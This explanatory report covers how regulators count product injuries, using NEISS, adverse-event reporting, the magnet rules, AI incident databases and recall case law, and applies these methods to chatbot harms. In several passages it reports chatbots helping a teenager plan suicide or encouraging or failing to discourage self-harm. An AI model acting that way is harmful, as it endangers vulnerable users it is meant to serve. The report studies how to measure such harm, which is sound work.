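A regulator may not have to decide whether a product caused a particular death, because the standard for a recall is a substantial product hazard. The CPSC acted on the treadmill's design without settling whether closer supervision would have saved the child. Similarly, a transcript in which a chatbot helps a teenager plan suicide is much stronger evidence that the design is dangerous than that the chatbot caused a particular death, provided that the failure was not a freak event and that the maker could have prevented it at reasonable cost.

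## Injury surveillance and incident databases

A regulator who has read one alarming transcript needs to know whether the same failure is hurting other people. For physical goods, regulators learn this through injury surveillance, the routine collection of injury reports to identify dangerous products and estimate how many people they hurt. The main American system is the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), which the CPSC has run since the 1970s. Chatbots have no equivalent, and most published counts of chatbot harm come from databases of news stories.

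### How NEISS produces a national estimate

NEISS uses records from a small sample of the more than 5,000 hospital emergency departments in the United States. CPSC staff sort hospitals into groups by location and annual emergency visits, with a separate group for children's hospitals, and draw a random sample from each group.

Coders at the sampled hospitals read the emergency records and pick out injuries that involved a consumer product. For each injury, they enter the patient's age and sex, the diagnosis, a short description and a numerical code for each product, up to three.

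Each recorded case then stands for many unrecorded ones. Leaving out some adjustments, its weight is

weight = hospitals in the group ÷ sampled hospitals that reported

If ten sampled hospitals represent 500 hospitals, each injury they record counts as 50. If two of the ten stop reporting, each injury the other eight record counts as 62.5. The national estimate is the sum of these weights.

In 2024 the sampled hospitals recorded 3,910 trampoline injuries, from which CPSC estimated 118,179 nationally, or about 30 for each recorded case. For chainsaws, the estimate was about 63 injuries per recorded case. The trampoline figure is probably lower because many children hurt on trampolines go to children's hospitals, where each case has a smaller weight.

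The CPSC publishes a margin of error with each estimate. It starts from the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard error divided by the estimate, and calculates a 95% confidence interval:

estimate ± 1.96 × estimate × CV

The trampoline estimate has a CV of 0.10, so the interval runs from about 95,000 to 141,000 injuries.

The CPSC's website gives no NEISS estimate if the figure is below 1,200 injuries, rests on fewer than 20 cases or has a coefficient of variation (CV) above 33%. At a CV of 33%, an estimate of 1,200 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 420 to 1,980. Analysts can pool several years of data to meet these limits, but NEISS still measures rare injuries poorly. The website would not give a figure as small as the 670 lawn dart injuries a year that the CPSC cited when it banned the darts.

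The margin of error accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for coding mistakes or possible differences between hospitals that stop reporting and those that continue. Only 77 of the 100 sampled hospitals reported in 2024.

An estimate also does not show that a product was at fault. CPSC's *NEISS Frequently Asked Questions* describes the injuries as associated with a product but "not necessarily caused by" it. A high estimate alone therefore does not justify a recall. The largest category in 2024 was stairs, ramps, landings and floors, with about 3.1 million injuries.

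### Voluntary reports on drugs and devices

Medicines regulators rely much more on voluntary reports. Doctors and patients can tell the FDA about a suspected reaction to a drug or a fault in a medical device, and manufacturers must pass on the serious reports they receive. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs the Yellow Card scheme, which began in 1964 after the thalidomide disaster. Because reports can come from anywhere, these systems can pick up a reaction so rare that a sample of 100 hospitals would probably miss it.

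In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of under-reporting and found that, in the median study, 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. The reports that are filed also lack a denominator, the number of users, units or uses needed to turn an injury count into a rate. Twenty reports of liver failure could come from a thousand patients taking a drug or from ten million.

Analysts get around the missing denominator by comparing reports with other reports. Suppose a regulator's database contains the following (the numbers are invented):

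| | Liver failure | Any other problem | All reports | Share that are liver failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 20 | 180 | 200 | 10% |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 | 1% |

The proportional reporting ratio is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. Liver failure makes up ten times as large a share of the reports on Drug X as of the reports on other drugs. Under a common rule of thumb, a ratio counts as a signal if it is at least 2, is based on at least three cases, and is unlikely to be due to chance according to a statistical test. Someone then reads the individual reports and looks for better data.

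The ratio does not measure risk, and publicity can change it. If a newspaper story about Drug X prompts 30 more people to report liver failures they would not otherwise have reported, liver failure accounts for 50 of 230 reports and the ratio rises to about 22, although the drug is no more dangerous. The ratio can also fall without the drug becoming safer. If 300 more patients report a bad taste instead, liver failure accounts for 20 of 500 reports and the ratio falls to 4.

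### The magnet rules

The CPSC's long dispute over high-powered magnets was largely about whether its injury estimate was good enough. Companies sold sets of small, very strong magnetic balls as desk toys for adults, under names such as Buckyballs and Zen Magnets. A child who swallows one ball will probably pass it, but two or more can attract each other through the walls of the intestine, trap the tissue between them and perforate it. The early symptoms resemble those of a stomach bug, so doctors can easily miss the cause.

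In 2012 the CPSC began proceedings to force recalls of magnet sets, and most American sales soon stopped. In October 2014 it issued a rule for all sellers that required every magnet in a set to be either too large to swallow or very weak, with a flux index (a measure of magnetic strength) of no more than 50. The rule effectively banned the sets, because weak magnets don't hold together in interesting shapes.

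The Commission's staff used NEISS to estimate that emergency departments treated 2,900 people between 2009 and 2013 for swallowing magnets that came, or possibly came, from these sets. That is about 580 a year, which would have been too few for the agency's website to show an estimate for a single year.

Zen Magnets, a small company in Colorado, challenged the rule. In Zen Magnets v. CPSC (2016), the Tenth Circuit court of appeals vacated it because the Commission's findings were incomplete and poorly explained. One problem was that the Commission had counted many records of injuries that only "possibly" involved magnet sets, without adequately explaining what those records showed about the sets. Emergency staff might have recorded only that a child had swallowed a magnet, which could have come from a refrigerator door, a toy or a piece of jewellery.

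The court also objected that the Commission had calculated the rule's benefits from injuries between 2009 and the middle of 2012, although injuries had fallen since then, which left less risk for a rule to remove. A good answer would have been that injuries had fallen because of the Commission's own enforcement and would rise again if sellers returned, but the court could review only the findings the Commission had made. The court also found that the Commission had not properly considered the sets' usefulness in science and education.

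Sellers did return. The CPSC later estimated that emergency departments treated about 1,300 swallowed-magnet cases a year from 2014 to 2016 and about 2,400 a year from 2017 to 2021. These estimates include all kinds of magnets, so they aren't comparable with the earlier figure of 580. Leah Middelberg and colleagues reported in 2021 that magnet cases at US poison centres were 444% higher in 2018 and 2019 than the yearly average for 2012 to 2017.

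Poison centre cases rose more than fivefold while the NEISS estimate nearly doubled. The two sources cover different years and use different definitions, which may explain some of the gap. But a poison centre learns of a case only if a parent or doctor phones, and publicity makes that more likely. Publicity affects NEISS less, although parents who have read about the danger will also be quicker to go to hospital.

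Meanwhile, the Commission was trying to make Zen Magnets recall its magnets in a separate case. An administrative law judge ruled largely for the company in 2016, but the Commission overruled him the next year. The company recalled the magnets in 2021 after further litigation.

The Commission issued a new rule in September 2022 with the same strength limit, covering magnetic jewellery and other amusement products as well as sets. Its staff had sorted the incidents by type of product and explained why many of the unidentified magnets probably came from products the rule would cover. They could also cite what had happened after the first rule ended. The Commission knew of seven deaths by then, two of them outside the United States. The Tenth Circuit upheld the new rule in March 2025.

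The first magnet rule failed even though everyone understood how the magnets injured children. Understanding how injuries happened had been enough to act on a single treadmill model, but a rule for a whole industry also required a defensible estimate of how many injuries it would prevent. A regulator writing a rule for chatbots would need the same kind of estimate and would have far worse records to base it on.

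### The remodelling of NEISS

In July 2026 the CPSC announced that a new system, NEISS-R, would replace its National Electronic Injury Surveillance System. It expects the replacement to be fully in effect by early 2027. According to CPSC (2026), the current network has roughly 70 hospitals and none in 14 states. The new one is meant to have 100 hospitals across all 50 states. Annual records would rise from about 400,000 to roughly 2 million, according to Foley & Lardner's *CPSC Announces Updated National Electronic Injury Surveillance System* (2026). Hospitals would send electronic health records to a contractor, Konza Health, whose software would filter them and pass the relevant parts to the agency.

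The agency had approached hospitals privately before it told the public. KFF Health News' *Trump Administration Demands Hospitals Share Emergency Room Records* found that the CPSC wanted hospitals to give Konza identifiable information on all their emergency patients, including names, addresses and diagnoses. Konza would then send the agency records of more than 10,000 conditions, among them childhood vaccine reactions and stingray injuries. Its representatives had told hospitals that taking part was "mandatory" or "required". Some hospitals doubted that the agency had the power to require this, and Mass General Brigham in Boston declined to join, citing patient privacy.

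Peter Feldman, then the acting chairman, defended the plan in an interview for Nextgov/FCW's *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026). He said Konza would first screen a wide range of injuries, then send the agency only what it needed. Konza would keep patients' contact details in a separate file for up to six months, for cases the CPSC wants to investigate in depth, which are fewer than 1% of the total under the existing system. The agency also wanted broad participation because, its spokesperson told KFF Health News, hospitals' freedom to opt out had limited the size and usefulness of the sample.

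Feldman also backed down on requiring hospitals to take part, saying that NEISS-R would remain voluntary. The agency blamed errors in slides that Konza had shown to hospitals, but Nextgov/FCW pointed out that the CPSC's own website still carried the legal argument for mandatory participation.

Democrats in Congress were not satisfied, and in a letter of 3 September, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they told Feldman to suspend the project immediately. The signatories included Representatives Jan Schakowsky and Kevin Mullin, according to Capitol Releases. The Democrats argued that NEISS had worked for decades without patients' names and that the agency had no credible reason to collect identifiable records of injuries unrelated to consumer products. They noted that Konza's draft contract promised to delete identifiable records after 30 days, which conflicted with Feldman's six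 months. They also noted that federal health privacy rules would no longer protect some of the data once Konza held it. They accused the agency of skipping the public notice and comment that federal law requires, and pointed out that it had mishandled the personal information of about 30,000 people between 2017 and 2019.

The lawmakers also warned that the plan would discourage people from seeking medical care (Seitz, Rosenfeld and Tahir, 2026, *Democrats Demand Trump Administration Halt Collection of Patients' ER Records*). That would also make the statistics less complete, because NEISS cannot count injured people who stay at home.

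The choice of hospitals could damage the national estimates more. The agency plans to work only with hospitals connected to a federal network for exchanging health data, and any of them can refuse. Weighting works only if the hospitals that report resemble the ones they represent. Two million records from hospitals that are connected and willing could therefore give a worse national estimate than 400,000 from a random sample. The larger set would probably still be better for spotting a new hazard, since one clear record can be enough to start an investigation.

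Changing the method will also make trends harder to interpret. If the estimate for some product jumps in 2027, the cause may be the software that replaced the coders. Running both systems side by side for a year would let the agency measure the difference. KFF Health News also raised the possibility that, without coders on site, hospital staff would no longer be trained in which details to write down. The magnet case gives the CPSC good reason to care whether a record names the product.

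### Could NEISS record chatbot harm?

At present, NEISS could record injuries linked to chatbots only by accident. Its product codes mostly describe physical things, such as trampolines, televisions and batteries. If a teenager hurt himself after months of talking to a chatbot, a coder would enter the object that injured him, if the case qualified at all. Under the NEISS manual, hospitals should not report suicide attempts by adults. A psychotic episode is not normally an injury, so it would not appear unless the patient also got hurt.

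The CDC used to fund broader data collection at some NEISS hospitals, which covered every injury whether or not a product was involved. Those data would have been a better starting point for studying self-harm, but the collection stopped after funding and staff cuts in 2025 and had not restarted by July 2026.

NEISS-R would screen records of intentional self-harm. Feldman explained that the CPSC wants to know what proportion of product injuries, such as carbon monoxide poisonings, are deliberate. He did not suggest looking at what the patient had been reading or whom they had been talking to. In its AI strategy of August 2026, the agency describes how its staff will use AI to analyse injury data and health records, but it does not address injuries from AI products.

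Au Yeung and colleagues propose that clinicians take a "technological history" when they assess new psychosis, mania or a marked change in behaviour. They would ask which AI systems the patient uses, for how long and at what hours, whether the patient has become attached to one, and what happens during breaks from it. If enough emergency doctors did this and recorded the answers, analysts could search the written case descriptions for chatbots without needing a new product code. They would still need at least 20 cases and an estimate of at least 1,200 to meet the agency's publication limits, and they would miss people who died without reaching a hospital.

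### Counting news stories

Most counts of AI incidents come from two public databases. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI systems. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both rely mainly on news reports.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tested what incident databases can show about chatbots and self-harm. They first asked how many of the conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm involved a chatbot encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025.

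Most of the entries were duplicates or general articles about how chatbots respond to suicidal users. Once the researchers removed them, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. This is probably an undercount, since the 2025 lawsuits against OpenAI alone described at least six fatal events in the United States.

The researchers found 2 entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025 in the AI Incident Database. For this database, they used a language model to estimate how many harms each entry described. The estimated total rose from 2 harms in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one about an OpenAI statement on users with suicidal thoughts and the other about chatbot characters apparently designed to promote harm.

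Mengesha and colleagues then made their own estimates from company and survey figures. The different measures of the same problem grew at very different speeds:

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Individual cases behind those entries | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated US conversations seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
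| Estimated number in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

On these estimates, the share of such conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33%, even as the total rose. The researchers call this pattern "mitigating", meaning use is growing while harm per use falls. They express only medium confidence in it. When they allowed for uncertainty in their inputs, 59% of their simulations gave that result, 10% showed harm per use rising, and the rest were inconclusive.

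Even medium confidence in these estimates may be too high. Both apply OpenAI's figures to every other company, including makers of companion chatbots, for which no such figures exist. The share of users in distress is a single number that OpenAI published in October 2025, so the estimated growth in these conversations reflects only growth in the number of users. The estimated improvement in responses is based on OpenAI's grading of its own models. Most of the 4 million bad responses also presumably led to no injury.

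The exercise is still useful for showing why a count from the press can rise faster than the harm. Mengesha and colleagues separate the amount of use, the harm per use and the chance that anyone reports it. Duplicates add another factor:

entries = use × harm per use × chance of coverage × entries per covered case

If use and harm per use stay the same, but journalists become twice as likely to cover a case and each covered case produces three times as many entries, the number of entries rises sixfold. Something like this happens after a prominent lawsuit. Reporters start asking about chatbots when a young person dies, relatives look through old conversations, and one death can produce separate stories about the lawsuit, the company's reply, the hearings and the new law. The number of entries can also fall while the harm continues, if attention wanes.

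Collecting more incidents doesn't remove the problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1,331 reported incidents involving children and AI, including 1,143 from the OECD monitor. The team excluded duplicates, and two researchers classified each incident by type of harm and the failure most closely linked to it. The most common type of harm to individual children was sexualisation, with 316 incidents, many involving fake images. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79 incidents and self-harm for 69.

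The 69 incidents are not a count of children whom chatbots led to self-harm, because the collection covers AI of all kinds, including social media recommendations and a school security system that mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. Each incident also has only one code for harm to the individual. Sewell Setzer's death, one of the best-known chatbot cases, is coded as "loss of life" and so is not among the 69.

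Jiao and colleagues describe their figures as frequencies within public reporting and warn that slow, private harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce an event that anyone would report. The study is more useful for finding out how things go wrong than how often. In 146 incidents, the main failure was over-reliance on the system or a misleadingly human design, which gives investigators a specific feature to examine.

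### New reporting channels

Few companies have to report individual chatbot injuries to a government. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but the authorities do not have to combine or publish the reports. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the reporting rules in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act concern catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a system. Neither law would normally require a company to report one user's suicide.

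Au Yeung and colleagues suggest adapting the Yellow Card scheme. They argue that the knowledge needed to deal with these cases is scattered. Clinicians see the patients but not the model, developers see the conversations but lack clinical training, and regulators can enforce rules but lack the information to know where to look. A shared reporting system could combine what each group knows. The MHRA already accepts Yellow Card reports about software and AI used as medical devices, so it would need to extend the scheme to general-purpose and companion chatbots.

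The idea is sound, though a chatbot report would need different information from a drug report. A packet of pills has a name, a dose and a batch number, but a chatbot can change overnight under the same name. A useful report would therefore give the date, the model version, the character or custom settings in use, whether the system remembered earlier conversations, and ideally the transcript. Doctors would also have to agree on what counts as a case. Like drug reporting schemes, the scheme would still miss most events and attract more reports after publicity. It would mainly be useful for finding patterns to investigate.

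California's SB 243, the companion chatbot law that the state passed in 2025, instead requires operators to count how many times they refer users to a crisis service. Each year, starting in July 2027, they must report the previous calendar year's total to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention and describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data.

These figures will be easy to misread. If two companion apps have a million users each, and one operator reports 20,000 referrals while the other reports 200, the first app may have more troubled users, may be better at detecting them, or may show a crisis number to people who are not in danger, such as someone typing a sad song lyric. The operator of an app that never detects suicidal thoughts would report zero. The law does not require operators to report how many users they have, how many users in danger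 they missed, or what happened after a referral. It would help to report the number of users and to have an independent check of how often each system recognises a suicidal user in a set of test conversations.

Adam's Law, which California's governor signed in September 2026, adds two ways to report problems with companion chatbots. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators that allow children to use their companion chatbots must, from July 2027, give the public a way to report child safety incidents to them. By 1 January 2028, the state's Attorney General must open a channel for consumers' complaints about companion chatbots, which is not limited to children. The law does not specify which questions the complaint form should include or whether the state must publish the results, nor does it require operators to forward the incident reports they receive.

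From July 2027, an operator that knows a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot must keep the relevant records for at least three years. An investigator who hears of a case months later should therefore still be able to read what the chatbot wrote.

The Attorney General's channel could support the same comparison that medicines regulators make if it collects all types of complaints about all products. Suppose 12% of the complaints about one app concern self-harm, compared with 3% of those about all the others. The reporting ratio is 4, which would justify asking the company for its records. The office should also ask when each incident happened and what prompted the complaint. Then, if 200 complaints arrive in the week after a television documentary, analysts can separate new incidents from old ones that people only then thought to report.

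## Injury rates, background rates and population studies

A regulator with a reliable injury count and a denominator must still compare the resulting rate with the background rate, which is how often the same people would suffer the same injury if the product did not exist. American courts and agencies have several times had to decide how low a rate can be and still justify action, and the leading cases set no minimum.

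### Paralysis on pool slides

The CPSC's first safety standard under the 1972 Act covered swimming pool slides. Its investigators found that people who slid in headfirst, mostly adults on their first try, could hit the bottom of the pool and injure their spinal cords. A bad entry could suddenly rotate the body and move the arms out of the way just before the head struck. The Commission found 11 cases of paraplegia in six years, when Americans had more than 350,000 slides in use. The pool industry's trade association, the National Swimming Pool Institute, put the risk at about one in 10 million, lower than the average person's risk of being killed by lightning.

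Aqua Slide 'N' Dive, which had made 95% of those slides, challenged the standard in Aqua Slide v. CPSC (1978). It argued that such a remote risk was reasonable and that the court should strike down the whole standard. Judge Roney rejected the first argument. He reasoned that paraplegia is so terrible that even this risk could be unreasonable if a standard was likely to reduce it without making slides much scarcer or less useful. The Commission still lost, because it could not show that its remedies would work.

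One remedy was a warning sign on each new slide. A member of the Institute's committee ran the only test of any sign, spending two days trying out an earlier version. People told him they understood the message about sliding on their bellies, but he doubted it, and few did more than glance at the sign. He thought signs could reduce the risk significantly but cautioned that their effect would be limited. The Commission then rewrote the signs to mention paralysis and did not test the new version. Some of the injured might have ignored any sign, since one had been drinking and another had dived through a hoop.

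The second remedy was a chain on the ladder. Deep water was the best protection against paralysis, but a slide there might tempt small children, who could then drown. The chain was supposed to warn them off. An Institute consultant had tried one on his neighbours' children at his backyard pool, and apparently did not think it would stop a child from climbing. The Commission's advice to install large slides in deep water depended on the chain and the signs to prevent drownings, so the court struck down the advice, the chain and the signs, but left the construction requirements in place.

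The Commission's evidence on costs was no better. A staff report predicted that the standard would cost the industry 20% of its sales over six years, but the Commission released it after the public comment period had closed, so nobody had a fair chance to challenge it. The Commission also had not checked whether a sign about paralysis, with no mention of how rare it was, would frighten away buyers who would have accepted the true risk.

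Judge Wisdom agreed with the result but thought his colleagues had asked for too much proof about the signs. He argued that some people read signs and act on them, and that the Commission had to show only that the signs would reduce injuries, not eliminate them. He thought the missing evidence on costs was enough to decide the case.

The 11 injuries look much less remote with another denominator:

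11 cases ÷ (350,000 slides × 6 years) ≈ 1 case per 190,000 slide-years

The true figure was probably somewhat worse, because fewer slides would have been in use in the earlier years. At that rate, a slide that lasts ten years has about a 1 in 19,000 chance of paralysing someone.

It is unclear whose risk the Institute's figure of one in 10 million describes, and whether it is per user or per ride. Roney called it once the risk to adults who slide headfirst and once the risk to slide users. If the figure is correct, 11 cases imply 110 million users or rides, or about 52 per slide per year. That is a plausible number of users but far too few rides, so the figure is probably the yearly risk to one user.

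Both rates can be correct, since a person about to use the slide cares about the risk to one user, while a family choosing a slide cares about the risk over its life. When applying the Forester formula, a regulator should measure the risk and the cost of the remedy for the same unit, whether a ride or a slide. A regulator that compares the risk of one ride with the cost of fitting a sign to a whole slide will make almost any remedy look too expensive.

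The total number of injuries also limits what a rule can achieve. Eleven cases in six years is fewer than two a year. The signs were required only on new slides, and about ten slides were in use for every one made in a year. If new slides were as dangerous as old ones, even a perfect sign would at first have prevented only about one case every five or six years.

### Wheels, steering arms and tractors

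Vehicle regulators have been able to act on rare failures more easily, partly because they can count broken parts instead of waiting for injuries. General Motors (GM) fitted about 810,000 wheels of one three-piece design to pickup trucks from the 1960 to 1965 model years, and some collapsed. The government produced sworn statements from 160 owners reporting 436 failures, or about one for every 1,900 wheels. Its statistician projected that the count would have reached 1,503 if investigators had contacted every owner known to have reported a failure.

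In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, Leventhal (1975) explained that a "significant" number of failures means more than a trivial number, and will not normally be a large share of the parts made. A court should compare the failure rate with that of similar parts and consider how much safety depends on the part. On that reasoning, a failure rate that would be tolerable in a door handle could show that a wheel is defective.

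GM blamed owners for overloading their trucks. But its own lawyer had said that everybody knew trucks were sometimes overloaded, and Leventhal counted failures from ordinary, foreseeable overloading as evidence of a defect. GM would be excused only if it proved that owners had grossly abused their trucks. Leventhal still sent the case back for trial, because some of the government's witnesses had loaded their trucks very heavily. One loaded truck weighed 9,700 pounds, although its plate gave a maximum of 7,500. Twelve years later, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia applied the same test, including the shift in the burden of proof, in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987).

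The government won a second case against GM without a single documented injury. In Cadillacs from 1959 and 1960, a steering part called the pitman arm could snap and leave the driver unable to steer. GM had sold 26,424 replacement arms for those two model years, compared with about 4,500 for the previous two and a similar number for the next two. In *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), the D.C. Circuit majority held that those sales, the failure of arms while people were driving, and the resulting loss of control proved an unreasonable risk of accidents, even though the cars had covered some 24 billion miles.

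Judge Leventhal dissented in part because he would have let GM try to prove that the failures were harmless. GM's expert had forecast about 250 more failures in the remaining cars, with one incapacitating injury, one lesser injury and less than a 1% chance of a death. The expert assumed that 2 in 64 failures led to an accident, the rate among the failures GM had confirmed from its complaint files. But GM had left out the reports it could not confirm, including about 19 alleged accidents. Counting all 158 reports would have raised the share that led to accidents from 3% to about 13%.

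Leventhal objected mainly that the 64 failures were a tiny sample of the thousands implied by replacement sales, and that nobody had shown the sample to be representative. GM had known early on about the unusual number of failures and could have asked its dealers and customers what happened in each one. Because it had not done so, he gave little weight to the absence of known injuries. An AI company that does not follow up its most alarming conversations would be in a similar position if it pointed out how few deaths it had heard of.

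The FTC had better accident records when it considered farm tractors. On some of International Harvester's gasoline tractors, loosening the fuel cap while the engine was hot could release a jet of fuel, which sometimes caught fire. The company had made about 1.3 million of these tractors since 1939, and twelve were known to have injured someone this way. One person died and eleven were burned, many of them severely.

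The FTC's *In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984) found that the company's failure to warn of a hazard in its tractors was unfair but not deceptive. A seller implies that a machine is reasonably fit for use, and these tractors were, with an accident rate below 0.001% over more than 40 years. The failure to warn was unfair despite that rate, because the injuries were grave and a warning was cheap by comparison. When the company later warned 630,000 tractor operators, the programme cost about $2.8 million, or less than $5 each.

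Farmers could have avoided the danger by leaving the cap alone, as the manuals instructed. The FTC decided that instruction was not enough, because the farmers did not know what could happen if they loosened the cap. One farmer had loosened it several times a day to stop a hissing noise. The agency still issued no order, because the company had already sent its warning and stopped making gasoline tractors.

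A dissenting commissioner thought the agency should consider risk rather than the number of people already hurt. The majority replied that after 40 years and hundreds of thousands of tractors, the accident rate was the best available measure of risk, and that indirect evidence is for problems with no such history. The company used hours of operation as the denominator instead, and put the rate at one fuel jet per 500 million hours.

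| Product | What the evidence showed | Approximate rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool slides | 11 cases of paraplegia in six years | 1 per 190,000 slide-years | Signs and ladder chain struck down |
| Truck wheels | 436 failures in owners' statements | 1 per 1,900 wheels | Sent back for trial |
| Cadillac steering arms | About 22,000 more replacements sold than usual, no documented injuries | 1 extra replacement per 13 cars | Unreasonable risk |
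| Gasoline tractors | 12 accidents with injuries in over 40 years | 1 per 108,000 tractors | Unfair practice, no order |

Injury rates do not predict the outcomes of these cases. If the average tractor worked for 20 years, tractor injuries were less than a tenth as common per machine-year as paralysis on slides, yet the FTC found a violation in the tractor case and the CPSC lost the slide case. The cases differed in their remedies. A letter explaining a hidden danger to farmers who do not know about it is likely to help, while the CPSC could not show that its signs were likely to help.

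### The Rock 'n Play and sudden infant death

Nobody doubted that the slides and tractors had caused those injuries. But when a baby dies asleep, the product may not have caused the death, because some babies die unexpectedly in any kind of bed.

Fisher-Price sold about 4.7 million Rock 'n Play Sleepers from October 2009 until April 2019. The sleeper held a baby on its back at a 30-degree angle. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021) reported that more than 50 babies died using one. CBS News' *Fisher-Price "ignored critical warnings" about infant sleeper* cited the CPSC's figure of more than 30.

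In December 2012 Fisher-Price learned that a 15-week-old baby had died in a Rock 'n Play the year before. The autopsy had found no specific cause, so the official cause was sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the term for an unexplained infant death. The company emailed the person who had reported the death, telephoned once, got no further reply and eventually closed the file. Among the users of a popular product, one such death would be expected by coincidence.

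A manufacturer could make the same argument about 50 deaths. In the 2010s about 90 of every 100,000 American babies died suddenly and unexpectedly in their first year, a category that includes SIDS and accidental suffocation in bed. Suppose each Rock 'n Play held one baby, and that those babies did 5% of their first year's sleeping in it:

4,700,000 × 90 ÷ 100,000 × 5% ≈ 210 deaths expected

These figures are at best weak evidence that the product was safer than average, although the known deaths are only about a quarter of the number expected. The 50 deaths are only those that someone connected with the product and reported, while the background rate comes from death certificates for the whole country. The background rate also includes babies who died on sofas, on soft bedding or face down. Parents who bought a Rock 'n Play might otherwise have used a flat, firm crib, as paediatricians recommended,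 so the fair comparison is with the much lower death rate in those cribs.

The way the babies died was better evidence. The CPSC was concerned that babies could roll over in the sleeper and suffocate, and in 2019 it hired a medical expert to study that risk. The expert concluded that the Rock 'n Play and similar products were unsafe for sleep. According to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, neither the agency nor any manufacturer had commissioned such research in nearly ten years of sales.

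Even the count of deaths reached decision-makers late. Early in 2018, CPSC employees compiling data for the commissioners found 15 deaths, and one of them wrote, "Holy cow! We need to discuss this." The law restricted what the agency could publish about a named company's product without the company's consent, and the public heard nothing for another year. Then the CPSC accidentally disclosed data on the deaths to Consumer Reports. Within days of learning that the magazine would publish the data, Fisher-Price decided to recall the product.

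Congress later banned inclined sleepers for infants and padded crib bumpers. In a letter to the CPSC about the new law, the House Committee on Oversight and Reform (2022) linked the two products to hundreds of infant deaths. The law gave manufacturers 180 days to comply, which was consistent with the CPSC's plan for its own rule to take effect that November.

### What no injuries can show

Fisher-Price had 62 babies try the Rock 'n Play at home in 2009, which its head of product safety described as more testing than usual. When asked about research showing that the sleeper's angle was safe, she said such research was unlikely to exist, because "people research things that are not safe".

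Suppose none of the 62 came to any harm. If the true risk to each baby is *p*, the chance that *n* babies all escape is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Statisticians usually look for the largest risk that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no injuries:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Under the rule of three, the risk could still plausibly be as high as 3 in *n* after *n* trials without an injury. For 62 babies, that is about 1 in 21. The deaths in the House count come to roughly one for every 94,000 units sold. To rule out a risk that small, the company would have needed a trial of about 280,000 babies with no deaths. Around 250 babies in a group that size would die unexpectedly in their first year anyway, so the trial would also need a comparison group.

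The rule of three is useful for judging an AI company's claim that it has found no failures. Suppose a company reviews 10,000 randomly chosen conversations with suicidal users and finds no harmful reply. The true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that there were 12 million such conversations in the US in 2025, and at that rate 3,600 of them would have included a harmful reply.

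The rule works only if someone would have noticed any injury that occurred. It could not have helped GM, which knew of no injuries but had relied on customers to complain.

### How many suicides to expect among chatbot users

Suicide has a high background rate compared with the effect a regulator might be looking for. Take a chatbot with 100 million adult users and a suicide rate of 14 per 100,000 a year, which is close to the recent rate for the whole US population:

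expected deaths = 100,000,000 × 14 ÷ 100,000 = 14,000 a year

About 14,000 users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. If 40% of users use the chatbot on a typical day, about 5,600 of them would have used it on the day they died. A regulator should therefore expect to hear of many people who talked to a chatbot shortly before their deaths. But the background rate does not explain or excuse a reply that encourages suicide.

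Now suppose the chatbot raises its users' risk by 1%. That is 140 extra deaths a year, many times the number in the lawsuits so far. But the annual total would also vary by chance. For independent rare events, the typical variation is about the square root of the expected number:

√14,000 ≈ 118 deaths

An increase of 140 deaths is hardly larger than the typical variation. Analysts usually want an effect about twice that variation before they rule out chance, which here means roughly 230 extra deaths, or a 1.7% rise.

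Uncertainty about the baseline is a bigger problem. The US suicide rate was 13.5 per 100,000 in 2020 and 14.2 in 2022. For 100 million people, that difference is 700 deaths, five times the effect in the example, and it has many possible causes. Chatbot users also differ from the general population in age, sex, income and health. If their true background rate were 13 or 15 instead of 14, the expected number of deaths would change by 1,000.

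If a chatbot prevented 140 suicides a year, that effect would be just as hard to detect. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a full analysis has to consider net harm, which is the harm a technology causes minus the harm it prevents. National statistics cannot currently show whether chatbots, on balance, slightly increase suicides, slightly reduce them or have no effect.

Larger effects are a different matter, even in much smaller groups. How far an effect stands out from chance depends on its size and on the expected number of deaths:

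effect ÷ typical chance variation = relative increase × √expected deaths

If a companion app had one million teenage users and the background rate were 7 suicides per 100,000 a year, about 70 deaths would be expected each year, with a typical variation of about 8. Doubling the risk would add 70 deaths, far too many to mistake for chance, while raising it by 10% would add only 7, which would be lost in the normal variation. Population statistics could therefore expose a very dangerous app within a year or so, but only if somebody knew which of the teenagers who died had been using it.

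### What companies have disclosed

In October 2025 OpenAI published the first large set of figures on users in distress. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so those shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

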